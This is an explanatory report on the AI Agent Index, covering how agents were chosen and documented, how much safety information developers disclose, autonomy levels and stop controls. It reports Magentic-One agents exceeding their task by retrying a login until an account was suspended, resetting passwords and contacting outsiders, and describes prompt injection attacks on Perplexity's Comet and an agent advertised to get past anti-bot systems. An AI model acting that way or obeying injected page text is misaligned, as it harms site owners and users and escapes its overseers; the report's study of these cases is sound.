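# The AI Agent Index and what it shows about safety disclosure for deployed AI agents

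## Why the index was created and what its first edition recorded

The AI Agent Index is a public database of AI agents in use. It lists each agent's developer, purpose and components, and what the developer has made public about risks and safety testing. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University and thirteen co-authors published the first edition, covering 67 systems, in February 2025. A second edition, covering 30 systems, followed in February 2026. They are called the 2024 and 2025 editions because each describes the field as of December 31 of the previous year.

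### What an agent is, and why a document about its model falls short

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks through tools, with limited human involvement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples. Most current agents are built around a foundation model, such as a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, which is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. On its own, a foundation model takes in text or images and returns an output. Scaffolding is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It keeps a plan, stores notes from earlier steps, passes the model's requests to a browser or a command line, and feeds the results back for the next step.

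The same model can perform differently under different scaffolding. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a report on the Microsoft agent of the same name, compares scores on WebArena, a test of 812 tasks on simulated websites. Three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 23.5% (BrowserGym), 32.8% (Magentic-One) and 37.2% (WebPilot) of the tasks. The gaps are approximate because WebArena has no hidden test set and developers report their own scores, but nobody could predict from a document about GPT-4o which of the three results to expect. When the Microsoft team replaced the part of Magentic-One that keeps a running plan and checks progress with a much simpler one, performance on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, dropped by 31%.

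Scaffolds can also change safety scores, though less predictably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another has several model instances work together. Each of these lowered the pooled score by 0.8 percentage points, within the margin Gringras had set in advance as equivalent. The third, a "map-reduce" scaffold that splits a task into pieces and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Its effect varied widely between models. On questions about sycophancy (roughly, telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

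Some of this comes from how the scores were measured. The map-reduce scaffold removed the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces it handed out, and question format alone shifts these scores. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that scaffolding makes models less safe, but much better evidence that a model's safety score can't be assumed to apply to an agent without testing the agent.

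Most documentation in 2024 was about models. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, benchmark results and safety features. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that prospective users could compare models on ethics and fairness as well as the usual performance measures. A system card is a developer's published account of a whole system's capabilities, safety tests and risks. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. *Policy Cards* (2025) applies similar reasoning to agents, since two agents built on the same model may behave differently because they operate under different constraints.

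Researchers had also built public databases. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much foundation model developers disclose, the AI Incident Database collects real-world failures, and the AI Risk Repository sorts the risks described in the literature. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found no equivalent for agents, so they created *The AI Agent Index* for users, developers, auditors and policymakers. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, also knew of no earlier equivalent. System cards came closest, but each developer decides whether to write one and what to include, which makes systems hard to compare. The index applies the same questions to every system.

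Casper and colleagues had a further reason to treat agents separately, which is that an agent can cause harm itself, for instance by hacking a website with nobody directing each step. Chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code they wrote.

### How the authors chose the systems

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and the authors did not propose one. They borrowed four marks of agency from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, and looked for systems that showed some combination of them to a significant degree:

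- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if in pursuit of a particular objective.
- Long-term planning: it can reason about a problem, construct a plan and execute it step by step.

Chan and colleagues meant these as matters of degree. In their example, someone doing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers, read them and write up the notes. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the rest, including choosing which papers count. Chan and colleagues also distinguished agency from autonomy. Many factory robots are autonomous because they run without an operator, but they aren't agents because they only do one job inside the factory.

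To qualify for the AI Agent Index, a system had to have meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already hold open-ended conversations and search the web. The index's other criteria formed a decision graph, which separated agentic systems from bare language models and from development frameworks (toolkits for building agents), and favoured systems that were products or available as open source. The last step of the graph allowed some discretion, which the index used only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner.

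The AI Agent Index excluded development frameworks without a qualifying flagship agent, such as AutoGPT and OpenAI Swarm, and the unnamed baseline agents that researchers build to try out a benchmark. It also excluded tools with one narrow job, such as proposing fixes for reported software problems, and assistants that did not meet the ChatGPT-4o threshold, such as IBM WatsonX. Many customer-service "agents" failed the criteria as well. The index left out older open-source projects that were no longer competitive off the shelf and anything released after 31 December 2024, including OpenAI's Operator. Different versions of one agent, or the same agent on different models, shared a single entry.

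From August 2024 to January 2025, the researchers looked for agents through web searches, academic literature, existing lists of agents and the leaderboards of benchmarks such as GAIA and SWE-bench, which tests software engineering. They drafted an agent card, the index's structured entry, for each system and sent it to the developer for comments and corrections. Only 36% of developers replied, so developers did not confirm or correct most of the entries. In January 2025 the researchers revised all the cards to describe the systems as of the end of December, and they cited archived copies of web pages that might change.

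### One card in detail: Magentic-One

An agent card has 33 fields in six groups: basic information, developer, system components, guardrails and oversight, evaluations, and ecosystem (which tools the agent works with and how much people use it). A guardrail is a control that prevents or limits harmful actions, such as requiring the user's confirmation. In red-teaming, a dedicated team systematically searches for weaknesses by trying to make the system misbehave. The card has separate fields for who did any external red-teaming, what access and methods they had, and what they found.

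Casper and colleagues printed the card for Magentic-One as their sample, partly because the system was recent and well documented. In Magentic-One, an "Orchestrator" agent plans the task and directs four others, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The table compares entries from the AI Agent Index's *Magentic One* card with those from its *Devin* card, which covers a commercial software-engineering agent made by Cognition AI.

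| Field | Magentic-One | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Date deployed | Announced 4 November 2023 | "Openly available", no date |
| Model | GPT-4o by default, o1 in experiments | Variable, including o1 |
| Reasoning, planning and memory | Orchestrator directs four sub-agents | Unknown |
| Possible actions | Web use (including posting), file commands, code | Code and queries in a browser, editor and shell |
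| Code | Public | Closed |
| Controls and guardrails | Advice to users: containers, log monitoring, human oversight | Offer to wait for confirmation on complex tasks; viewable worklogs |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Logs while the system runs | Unknown |
| Benchmarks | GAIA 38%, AssistantBench 27.7%, WebArena 32.8% | SWE-bench 13.86% |
| Safety policy | Red-teaming, information sharing, security controls | Unknown |
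| Developer's safety evaluations | Ad hoc tests, including for prompt injection | None |
| External red-teaming | None | None |

Both cards give the most detail on what the agent can do. Magentic-One's has far more information on safety than Devin's, but it has gaps in the same places. All three external red-teaming fields are empty, no customer restrictions are listed, and the development cost is unknown. Even the filled fields may contain little information. The entry under monitoring and shutdown, for example, describes logs that allow someone to notice bad behaviour but includes no procedure for stopping the agent.

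The card's announcement date for Magentic-One is a year too early. Fourney and colleagues announced the system in a post dated 4 November 2024, after running their experiments between August and October 2024. The card also gives the default model's full name as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, a version dated six months after the announcement date it lists. The same error appears in the printed sample and on the website. It would not have affected whether the system qualified, but it would misplace Magentic-One on any timeline of deployments.

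The benchmark entry also needs care because its three scores come from two different configurations. The 38% on GAIA comes from a set-up in which OpenAI's o1-preview took over part of the planning and the coding. Fourney and colleagues measured 32.33% with GPT-4o alone, which the card names as the default. The AssistantBench figure also comes from the mixed set-up, while the WebArena figure comes from GPT-4o alone, because o1 refused to complete 26% of the tasks on one of the WebArena sites.

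The safety entry omits more detail. The card mentions ad hoc evaluations of failures and safety concerns, plus tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside content to hijack an agent) that found no problems. In the technical report, Fourney and colleagues say that a faulty set-up kept the agents from logging in to a test website. The agents kept trying until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset its password. In a few cases they sought help from people outside the test. They tried to post on social media and to email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped them. Someone deciding how closely to supervise Magentic-One would want to know this, but would have to follow the card's link to find it. Fourney and colleagues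 also reported their own red-teaming in the announcement, which does not count for the external fields.

### What the 67 cards contained

At the end of 2024, 45 of the 67 systems came from developers in the United States. Companies had built 49 and academic groups 18. The company category includes start-ups, although Iyer attributes the 49 to "big AI companies". Fifty systems specialised in software engineering or operating a computer, and the rest were general-purpose reasoning systems, research assistants, robot controllers and a few niche products. About half had first appeared in the second half of the year.

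The search method probably affected some of these figures. The AI Agent Index covers only systems described in English, which favours American developers. The leaderboards used in the search rank coding and computer-use agents, while the selection criteria excluded most customer-service products. The index also excludes systems that were obsolete by the end of 2024, so agents from 2023 were less likely to appear, and the growth in deployments probably looks steeper than it was.

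The disclosure counts are what the edition is best known for.

| Publicly available | Systems (of 67) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| External safety evaluations | 6 | 9.0% |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 | 7.5% |

Public code and public safety information came largely from different developers. Sixteen of the 18 academic systems had public code, compared with 17 of the 49 company systems, or about a third. Most of the published safety testing came from a few large companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The gap between documentation and safety evaluations is wide enough that it would remain even if the index contained a fair number of mistakes. The exact shares are less certain because they rest on counts of five and six, so a different judgement on two or three borderline cards, such as whether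 to count Magentic-One's ad hoc tests, would change them noticeably.

The counts also reflect only what developers published, and a developer may test an agent thoroughly without publishing anything about it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed internal documents and practices, especially since only 36% of developers replied. The cards add to the problem because they use "None" or "Unknown" wherever information was missing. Devin's card lists the safety policy as "Unknown" and the safety evaluations as "None", so a reader cannot tell whether Cognition AI ran no evaluations or ran some without publishing them. The 2025 edition distinguishes the two cases.

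Casper and colleagues list other limits. The index favours publicly available agents over those that organisations run internally, and includes relatively few from non-Western developers. The cards have no field for real-world safety incidents, so they don't show whether an agent has caused harm in use. With more than 2,200 fields to fill, Casper and colleagues expected some errors despite checks by several people. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page has a form for corrections.

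## How the 2025 edition chose and documented its 30 agents

The 2025 edition covers 30 systems instead of 67 and records more about each, which *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes as a choice of depth over breadth. The team wanted highly agentic products with a large real-world impact, and expected the most widely deployed agents to have the most impact. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led the project, and Casper and Kolt supervised it. The paper was published in June 2026 in the peer-reviewed proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

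The 2025 edition also changed most of the fields that describe an agent. Of the 41 fields, 9 are unchanged from the 2024 edition, 16 are adapted from older fields and 16 are new. It dropped eight old fields. Because the two editions cover different systems and use mostly different fields, they don't form a time series, and a change in a percentage between them is weak evidence that developers became more or less open.

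### The inclusion test

An agent had to meet every agency criterion, at least one impact criterion and every practicality criterion as of 31 December 2025.

| Group | Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (all four) | Autonomy | Level L2 or higher |
| | Goal complexity | At least three tool calls on its own, from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions |
| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and the ability to choose tools |
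| | Generality | Handles under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks |
| Impact (any one) | Public interest | 10,000 Google searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for open-source projects |
| | Market significance | Developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | Covered by the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, or a signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments |
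| Practicality (all three) | Public availability | A public product, not an internal tool or limited pre-release |
| | Deployability | Works off the shelf, without software engineering expertise |
| | General purpose | Can do general-purpose tasks in practice, however the developer advertises it |

The agency criteria draw partly on *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which grades agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The index turns these scales into minimum requirements, some of them low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the length of a plan as a rough proxy for goal complexity, so counting tool calls has some basis, but an agent could reach three by running a search, opening a page and saving a note. Their efficacy scale also takes into account how consequential the environment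 is, whereas write access alone doesn't distinguish an agent that tidies files from one that makes payments.

Two of the three impact criteria concern the developer rather than the agent, so a little-used product from a company worth $1 billion meets the impact requirement, while a start-up's product needs enough searches or stars. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours established, well-funded companies.

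### The autonomy levels

The L1 to L5 scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each level corresponds to a role for the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and needs approval to carry out its own suggestions. |
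| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take over at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for feedback or preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it can't proceed alone, for example to get a password or approval for a consequential action. |
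| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has a low autonomy level if it must consult the user before each action, and a simple one can have a high level if it runs calculations in the background all day.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, separates scales based on the user's role, like Feng and colleagues', from scales based on the agent's role or task performance, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Staufer and colleagues use both of these scales to set the autonomy threshold. They equate L2 on Feng's scale with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "intermediate autonomy", at which a system performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical determinations. The match is loose,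 because Feng and colleagues describe L2 as the level with the most frequent communication between user and agent, and the quoted definition sounds closer to L3. L2 is therefore the more lenient threshold. The difference matters most for chat assistants that stop after each set of actions and wait for the user.

Many products span several levels, depending on their settings. Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4, so a product can evidently qualify even if some of its modes fall below L2.

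Feng and colleagues proposed measuring autonomy by experiment. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent reached a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate would determine the agent's level. Staufer and colleagues instead assigned levels from documentation and product interfaces, so an L4 on a card is their interpretation of how the product is supposed to work.

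### Why Claude Code qualified and GitHub Copilot did not

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for working in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. It edits files and runs commands, and with automatic approval switched on, it can plan and take several steps using different tools. An agent had to meet only one of the three impact criteria, and Claude Code met all three. Searches peaked at 348,625 a month, its GitHub page had 50,700 stars, and Anthropic, worth $183 billion, met the developer criterion several times over. Anyone could subscribe, and the cheapest listed plan was $20 a month.

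Anthropic advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but Staufer and colleagues included it under the general-purpose criterion because it can perform general-purpose tasks by writing and running code. They excluded another candidate, GitHub Copilot's agent, as narrow and coding-only, although it would have met an impact criterion through its owner, Microsoft.

That line is hard to check from outside because the paper's appendix lists the rejected candidates without giving a reason for each. Devin, which had a card in the 2024 edition, was a candidate but is not among the final 30. The coding tool Cursor is also missing, while OpenAI's Codex is included. All three write and run code, so the decision depended on a judgement about how much else each one can do.

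The AI Agent Index website groups the agents by how people mainly use them:

| Type | Agents |
|---|---|
| Chat (12) | Claude, Claude Code, Gemini, Gemini CLI, Kimi OK Computer, Manus, MiniMax Agent, ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Perplexity, AutoGLM |
| Browser (5) | Alibaba Mobile-Agent, ByteDance UI-TARS-desktop, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon, Perplexity Comet |
| Enterprise (13) | Browser Use, Glean Agents, Gemini Enterprise, HubSpot Breeze Agents, IBM watsonx Orchestrate, Microsoft Copilot Agents, n8n, OpenAI Agent Builder, Salesforce Agentforce, SAP Joule Agents, ServiceNow AI Agents, Writer Action Agent, Zapier Agents |

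The browser group includes agents that operate a phone or desktop. Enterprise products are mostly platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The website lists Browser Use under enterprise, but the paper's discussion of autonomy counts it among the five browser agents, so figures broken down by type could be off by one.

### From 95 candidates to finished entries

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, all in their research modes, which agents were the most significant. They separately asked ChatGPT about coding agents that could do other kinds of work. This produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with the 2024 edition, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard and AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. In unclear cases, they filled in the agent's entry before deciding whether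 to keep it.

Seven of the nine authors wrote the entries. Each covered particular fields across the agents, so that one person would apply the same standard to, say, every entry on sandboxing. However, one person's lenient reading could affect a whole field. Yawen Duan of Concordia AI also led the work on Chinese agents. This brought in language skills, but some differences between Chinese and other entries could come from the annotator. For platforms, annotators described the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, which may be quite unlike a typical one.

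At least one other annotator reviewed each entry. Reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%, and settled them through discussion. The error rate may be higher, because someone who checks a finished entry will usually disagree with it less often than someone who starts from a blank field, and two annotators can miss the same document.

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 search the web for primary sources on each field. The model proposed a corrected entry with links, a confidence rating and a list of discrepancies. An annotator compared this with the existing entry and checked the sources by hand. The prompt included the existing entry, so this step checked the annotators' work rather than repeating it independently.

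Finally, on 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues sent companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. By publication, 23% had responded in some way, and only 4 of 30 had given substantive comments. The response rate was higher for the 2024 edition, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic developers it covered, who tended to reply.

The annotators did not test the agents. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but only to see the interface. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. A card can therefore record that an agent has a stop button, but not whether the button stops the agent in time.

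Like the 2024 edition, the 2025 edition misses any safety testing that a company does not publish. Annotators covered material in English and Mandarin, and two native Chinese speakers reviewed the entries on safety frameworks. Staufer and colleagues warn that the index may understate the safety practices of developers who publish mainly in other languages. The language limit could also have kept some products off the candidate list.

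### What the fields record

Staufer and colleagues report 45 fields in six categories. The inclusion criteria are among these 45, as the list in the appendix shows, although the paper's description makes them sound extra.

| Category | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion criteria | 4 | Search volume, GitHub stars, valuation, developer memberships |
| Product overview | 8 | Release date, advertised use, price |
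| Company and accountability | 8 | Legal entity, terms of service, safety framework |
| Technical capabilities | 8 | Model, possible actions, memory |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level, approval requirements, emergency stop |
| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | Whether the agent identifies itself as AI, conduct on the web |
| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | See below |

Each agent has 45 fields, 41 in the six descriptive categories and four for inclusion, which makes 1,350 entries across the 30 agents. The 120 inclusion entries cover popularity, size and memberships. They have little bearing on how open a developer is about its agent, and the cards on the website leave them out.

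The eight safety fields are:

- technical guardrails, including any that a platform's customers can add;
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do;
- the types of risk evaluated;
- internal safety evaluations and their results;
- third-party testing specific to the agent, excluding general compliance audits;
- benchmark results reported by the developer;
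- bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and other arrangements for disclosing vulnerabilities;
- known incidents and reported vulnerabilities in 2025.

The number of filled safety fields is only a rough measure of how open a developer is about safety. The count includes benchmark results, which often concern capability, and incidents, which outside researchers may have published. It leaves out the company's safety framework and the agent's stop controls, which belong to other categories.

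Blank fields carry one of three markers. "None found" means the annotators found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed the item doesn't exist. "Not applicable" means the question doesn't fit the agent, as with the parent-company field for Claude Code. If a company tests its agent privately, the correct marker for internal evaluations is "None found".

### What counts as disclosed

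Staufer and colleagues printed the Claude Code entry as their sample because it has no fields marked "None" or "None found". The entry is also a good test of the method because annotators had to describe the agent, not its underlying model. Under the annotation guide, evaluations of a model alone don't count "unless properly contextualized", a phrase the guide doesn't define.

On the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* card, the guardrail and sandboxing fields describe the product itself. Claude Code is read-only by default, asks permission before editing files or running commands, and can confine commands to an isolated part of the computer. The bug bounty entry is just "Yes", and the incidents entry lists a cyber-espionage campaign. The other four safety fields, on risks, internal evaluations, third-party testing and benchmarks, refer to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

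The allowance seems reasonable for internal evaluations, since these can test more than the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes a test of malicious use of Claude Code, in which the model had the product's standard tools. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each, and Opus 4.5 refused 77.8% of the time. The rate rose to 97.35% when Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder, each time the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. Anthropic said it would use both measures in Claude Code.

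The third-party entry is harder to defend. It cites a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often prompt injections succeed against models that use tools. Opus 4.5 did well compared with other models, but the benchmark doesn't test Claude Code's permission requests or sandbox. Anthropic also reported tests in coding environments, which are closer to how people use Claude Code. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 10% when the attacker had 200. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, using a Gray Swan tool, without additional safeguards.

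"Disclosed" in the index therefore means that annotators found public information they considered relevant to the agent. It doesn't mean that the developer tested the finished product, that the results were good, or even that the card contains the results. The benchmark field for Claude Code, for example, refers to the system card without giving any scores.

A filled field also may not cover every version of the agent. Claude Code users can choose among Claude models, and the default depends on their subscription. In the malicious-use test, with both protective measures in place, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 84.29% of the time, about 13 percentage points less often than Opus 4.5.

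## What the 2025 edition found, and how firm the numbers are

At the end of 2025, less than half of the safety information that Staufer and colleagues looked for was public. They checked eight safety fields for each of 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 fields (56%) were blank. Enterprise agents had the largest share of blanks at 66% (69 of 104 fields), followed by browser agents at 60% (24 of 40) and chat agents at 44% (42 of 96).

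The disclosure gaps were widest for testing. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. However, 18 agents had a bug bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published the most information. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, but half of those entries come from the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer had information in one field each. Manus is on the list of agents with known incidents, so if that list and the field count are both right, its one filled field records a security problem and may not reflect any disclosure by the company.

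Enterprise vendors mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. All but 5 of the 30 agents had documented compliance standards, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which concern how a company manages information security. A business buying one of these products can usually find out whether the vendor holds a security certificate, but rarely how often prompt injection attacks on the agent succeed.

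The number of agents with their own system card is less clear, because the paper gives two counts. Staufer and colleagues name four systems with agent-specific cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one. The lower count may leave out agents whose tests appear in a document about a model, as Claude Code's do. Both counts include Gemini 2.5 Computer Use even though it isn't one of the 30 entries, which cover Google's Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. A strict count of the 30 could therefore be as low as one.

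### Testing the 56% figure

Two of the eight safety fields fit poorly in a measure of safety disclosure. A blank incident field may mean that nothing went wrong, and benchmark results mostly concern what an agent can do. Staufer and colleagues chart the blanks for each field, so readers can recalculate the figure without these two. The last column of the table gives the nearest matching count from the text of their paper.

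| Safety field | Blank | Filled | Count in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 9 | 21 | 9 agents have none documented |
| Sandboxing | 17 | 13 | 9 document it |
| Risks evaluated | 19 | 11 | No direct match |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 | 9 | 5 disclose results |
| Third-party testing | 22 | 8 | 3 have documented tests |
| Benchmarks | 15 | 15 | 9 report computer-use or coding benchmarks |
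| Bug bounties | 8 | 22 | 18 run a programme |
| Known incidents | 22 | 8 | 8 have incidents or reported concerns |

The headline figure barely changes without the two doubtful categories, benchmarks and incidents. Of the remaining 180 fields, 96 are blank, or 53%. The chart adds up to 133 blanks rather than 135, and if both missing blanks are among those 180 fields, the share is 54%.

Most developers tell customers something about how they try to keep an agent under control, but far fewer publish evidence that it works. The average doesn't show this difference. Of the 90 fields covering guardrails, sandboxing and bug bounties, 34 (38%) are blank, compared with 62 of the 90 (69%) covering risks evaluated, internal evaluations and third-party testing.

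Even the 69% may be too high. Several rows of the table have more filled fields than the text suggests, presumably because an entry can mention testing without giving results. The counts for third-party testing are the hardest to reconcile. The text reports no information for 23 agents and documented tests for only three (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four of the 30 unexplained. Claude Code is not among the three, although its third-party field cites Gray Swan's benchmark.

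The 30 agents also come from only 22 developers. OpenAI has five, Google three and Anthropic two, so one company's publishing policy can affect how much is disclosed for several agents. These three companies are among the most open, so counting by developer instead of by agent would probably show less disclosure.

The 56% is a fairly robust measure of what an outsider could find at the end of 2025, but not of how much testing developers did.

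### Autonomy and the means to stop an agent

Browser agents generally had the highest autonomy, at L4 to L5, while chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3. Users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet could not easily intervene between giving the agent a task and getting the result. But OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is at L2 to L4 in one of the paper's charts, and four browser agents asked for approval before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

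A person building an agent on an enterprise platform works at L1 or L2, choosing the triggers and permitted actions, sometimes with AI help, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. An incoming email or a database change can start it, and it can act without anyone watching.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none despite running autonomously: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. These four may still have a stop button that the documentation doesn't mention. On some enterprise platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which is a disruptive way to halt one faulty agent.

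Users' ability to monitor agents also varied. Ten agents gave users detailed traces of their actions, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. For many enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not determine whether customers could inspect individual runs.

### Dependence on three model families

Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Ten of these agents were made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and ran on their developer's own models. Chinese developers also used their own models. If all five Chinese agents did so, about 15 agents, or half the index, depended mainly on another company's model.

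For those 15, a price rise, an outage or a safety problem at one supplier could affect many products at once. Nine enterprise platforms let customers choose between models, which makes it easier to leave a supplier but means there is no single agent to test. Staufer and colleagues see one advantage in the concentration, since evaluators can focus on a handful of models. But that helps only with risks that come from the models. The scaffolding differs from product to product, and outsiders could not inspect it for the 23 of 30 agents that were fully closed source.

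### Identifying agents to people and websites

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people that they were dealing with an AI. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing that they are AI, but that claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because nobody tested what the agents did in conversation. Enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to the customer. Only three agents supported watermarks in the images or other media they generated.

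Websites can recognise automated visitors by their network (IP) address and their user-agent string, a short label that a program usually sends to name the browser or bot making the request. Seven agents had published stable labels and address ranges that a website could check. Six used labels resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their visits looked like ordinary human traffic. Some of this follows from the design, since an agent that runs inside a browser on the user's own computer shares that computer's address.

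ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its web requests. OpenAI attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, which websites can check against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but forging the signature would require OpenAI's private key. A valid signature shows where the request came from, but not that the user authorised the action or that the agent is behaving safely.

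Many sites also have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from, though compliance is voluntary. The file was designed for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and developers disagree about whether it applies to an agent fetching one page for one person. The developers of six agents stated that their crawlers respected robots.txt. For 16 agents, there was no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep bots out) or how the agent accessed the web. Browser Use advertised the ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

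### American and Chinese developers

Developers incorporated in the United States made 21 of the agents and Chinese developers made five. Of the other four, two came from Germany, one from Norway and one from the Cayman Islands. Across the index, 15 agents referred to a company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and ten had none documented, which leaves five agents unaccounted for.

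Only one of the five Chinese agents had a safety framework, and only one had documented compliance standards. Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply without documenting it publicly. With only five agents, each accounts for 20 percentage points, and a chart in the paper shows one of the two shares as 40% instead of 20%. The difference from American developers is large enough to investigate, but we can't tell from these numbers how safely Chinese companies build their agents.

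### Who controls what: three case studies

Staufer and colleagues describe three agents in more detail, one of each type. The three differ in how control is divided between the company that makes the model, the company that builds the agent and the person or business that uses it.

OpenAI controls most of ChatGPT Agent. It makes the model and scaffolding, and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent runs, with limited network access from the command line. This lets OpenAI test the parts together and fix a problem wherever it arises. Its tests included jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), cyber capabilities and autonomy. The agent operates at autonomy levels L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Users still have some control, but may not always realise when it matters, because they use the same chat window for harmless questions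 and tasks with real consequences.

HubSpot Breeze provides templates that businesses fill in to make their own agents. HubSpot, which sells customer relationship software, automatically chooses among OpenAI's models and adds a protective layer called PurpleLlama. The business decides what its agent may do and whether it needs approval. Approval is required by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it, at autonomy level L5.

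No company in this chain has complete information about the agent. OpenAI doesn't know what each business will build, HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model. Breeze has some protection because it works mainly with internal databases and company tools, although mistakes in a customer database can still do harm. HubSpot reported a penetration test (a simulated attack) by the security firm PacketLabs but didn't publish the method or results. A customer would have to test its own agent to learn how it behaves.

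Perplexity's Comet raises a different problem, because it acts on websites whose owners may have no relationship with Perplexity. Staufer and colleagues rated it L4 to L5 and found no agent-specific safety evaluations, third-party tests, benchmark results or sandboxing. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as a command and carry it out, and that a crafted link could extract data from services connected to the browser.

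Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", and so need not follow robots.txt. Amazon disagreed and sued Perplexity in the Northern District of California in November 2025, according to the lawyers Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). Amazon objected, among other things, that Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The reference list in the index's paper incorrectly gives the court as the Western District of Washington.

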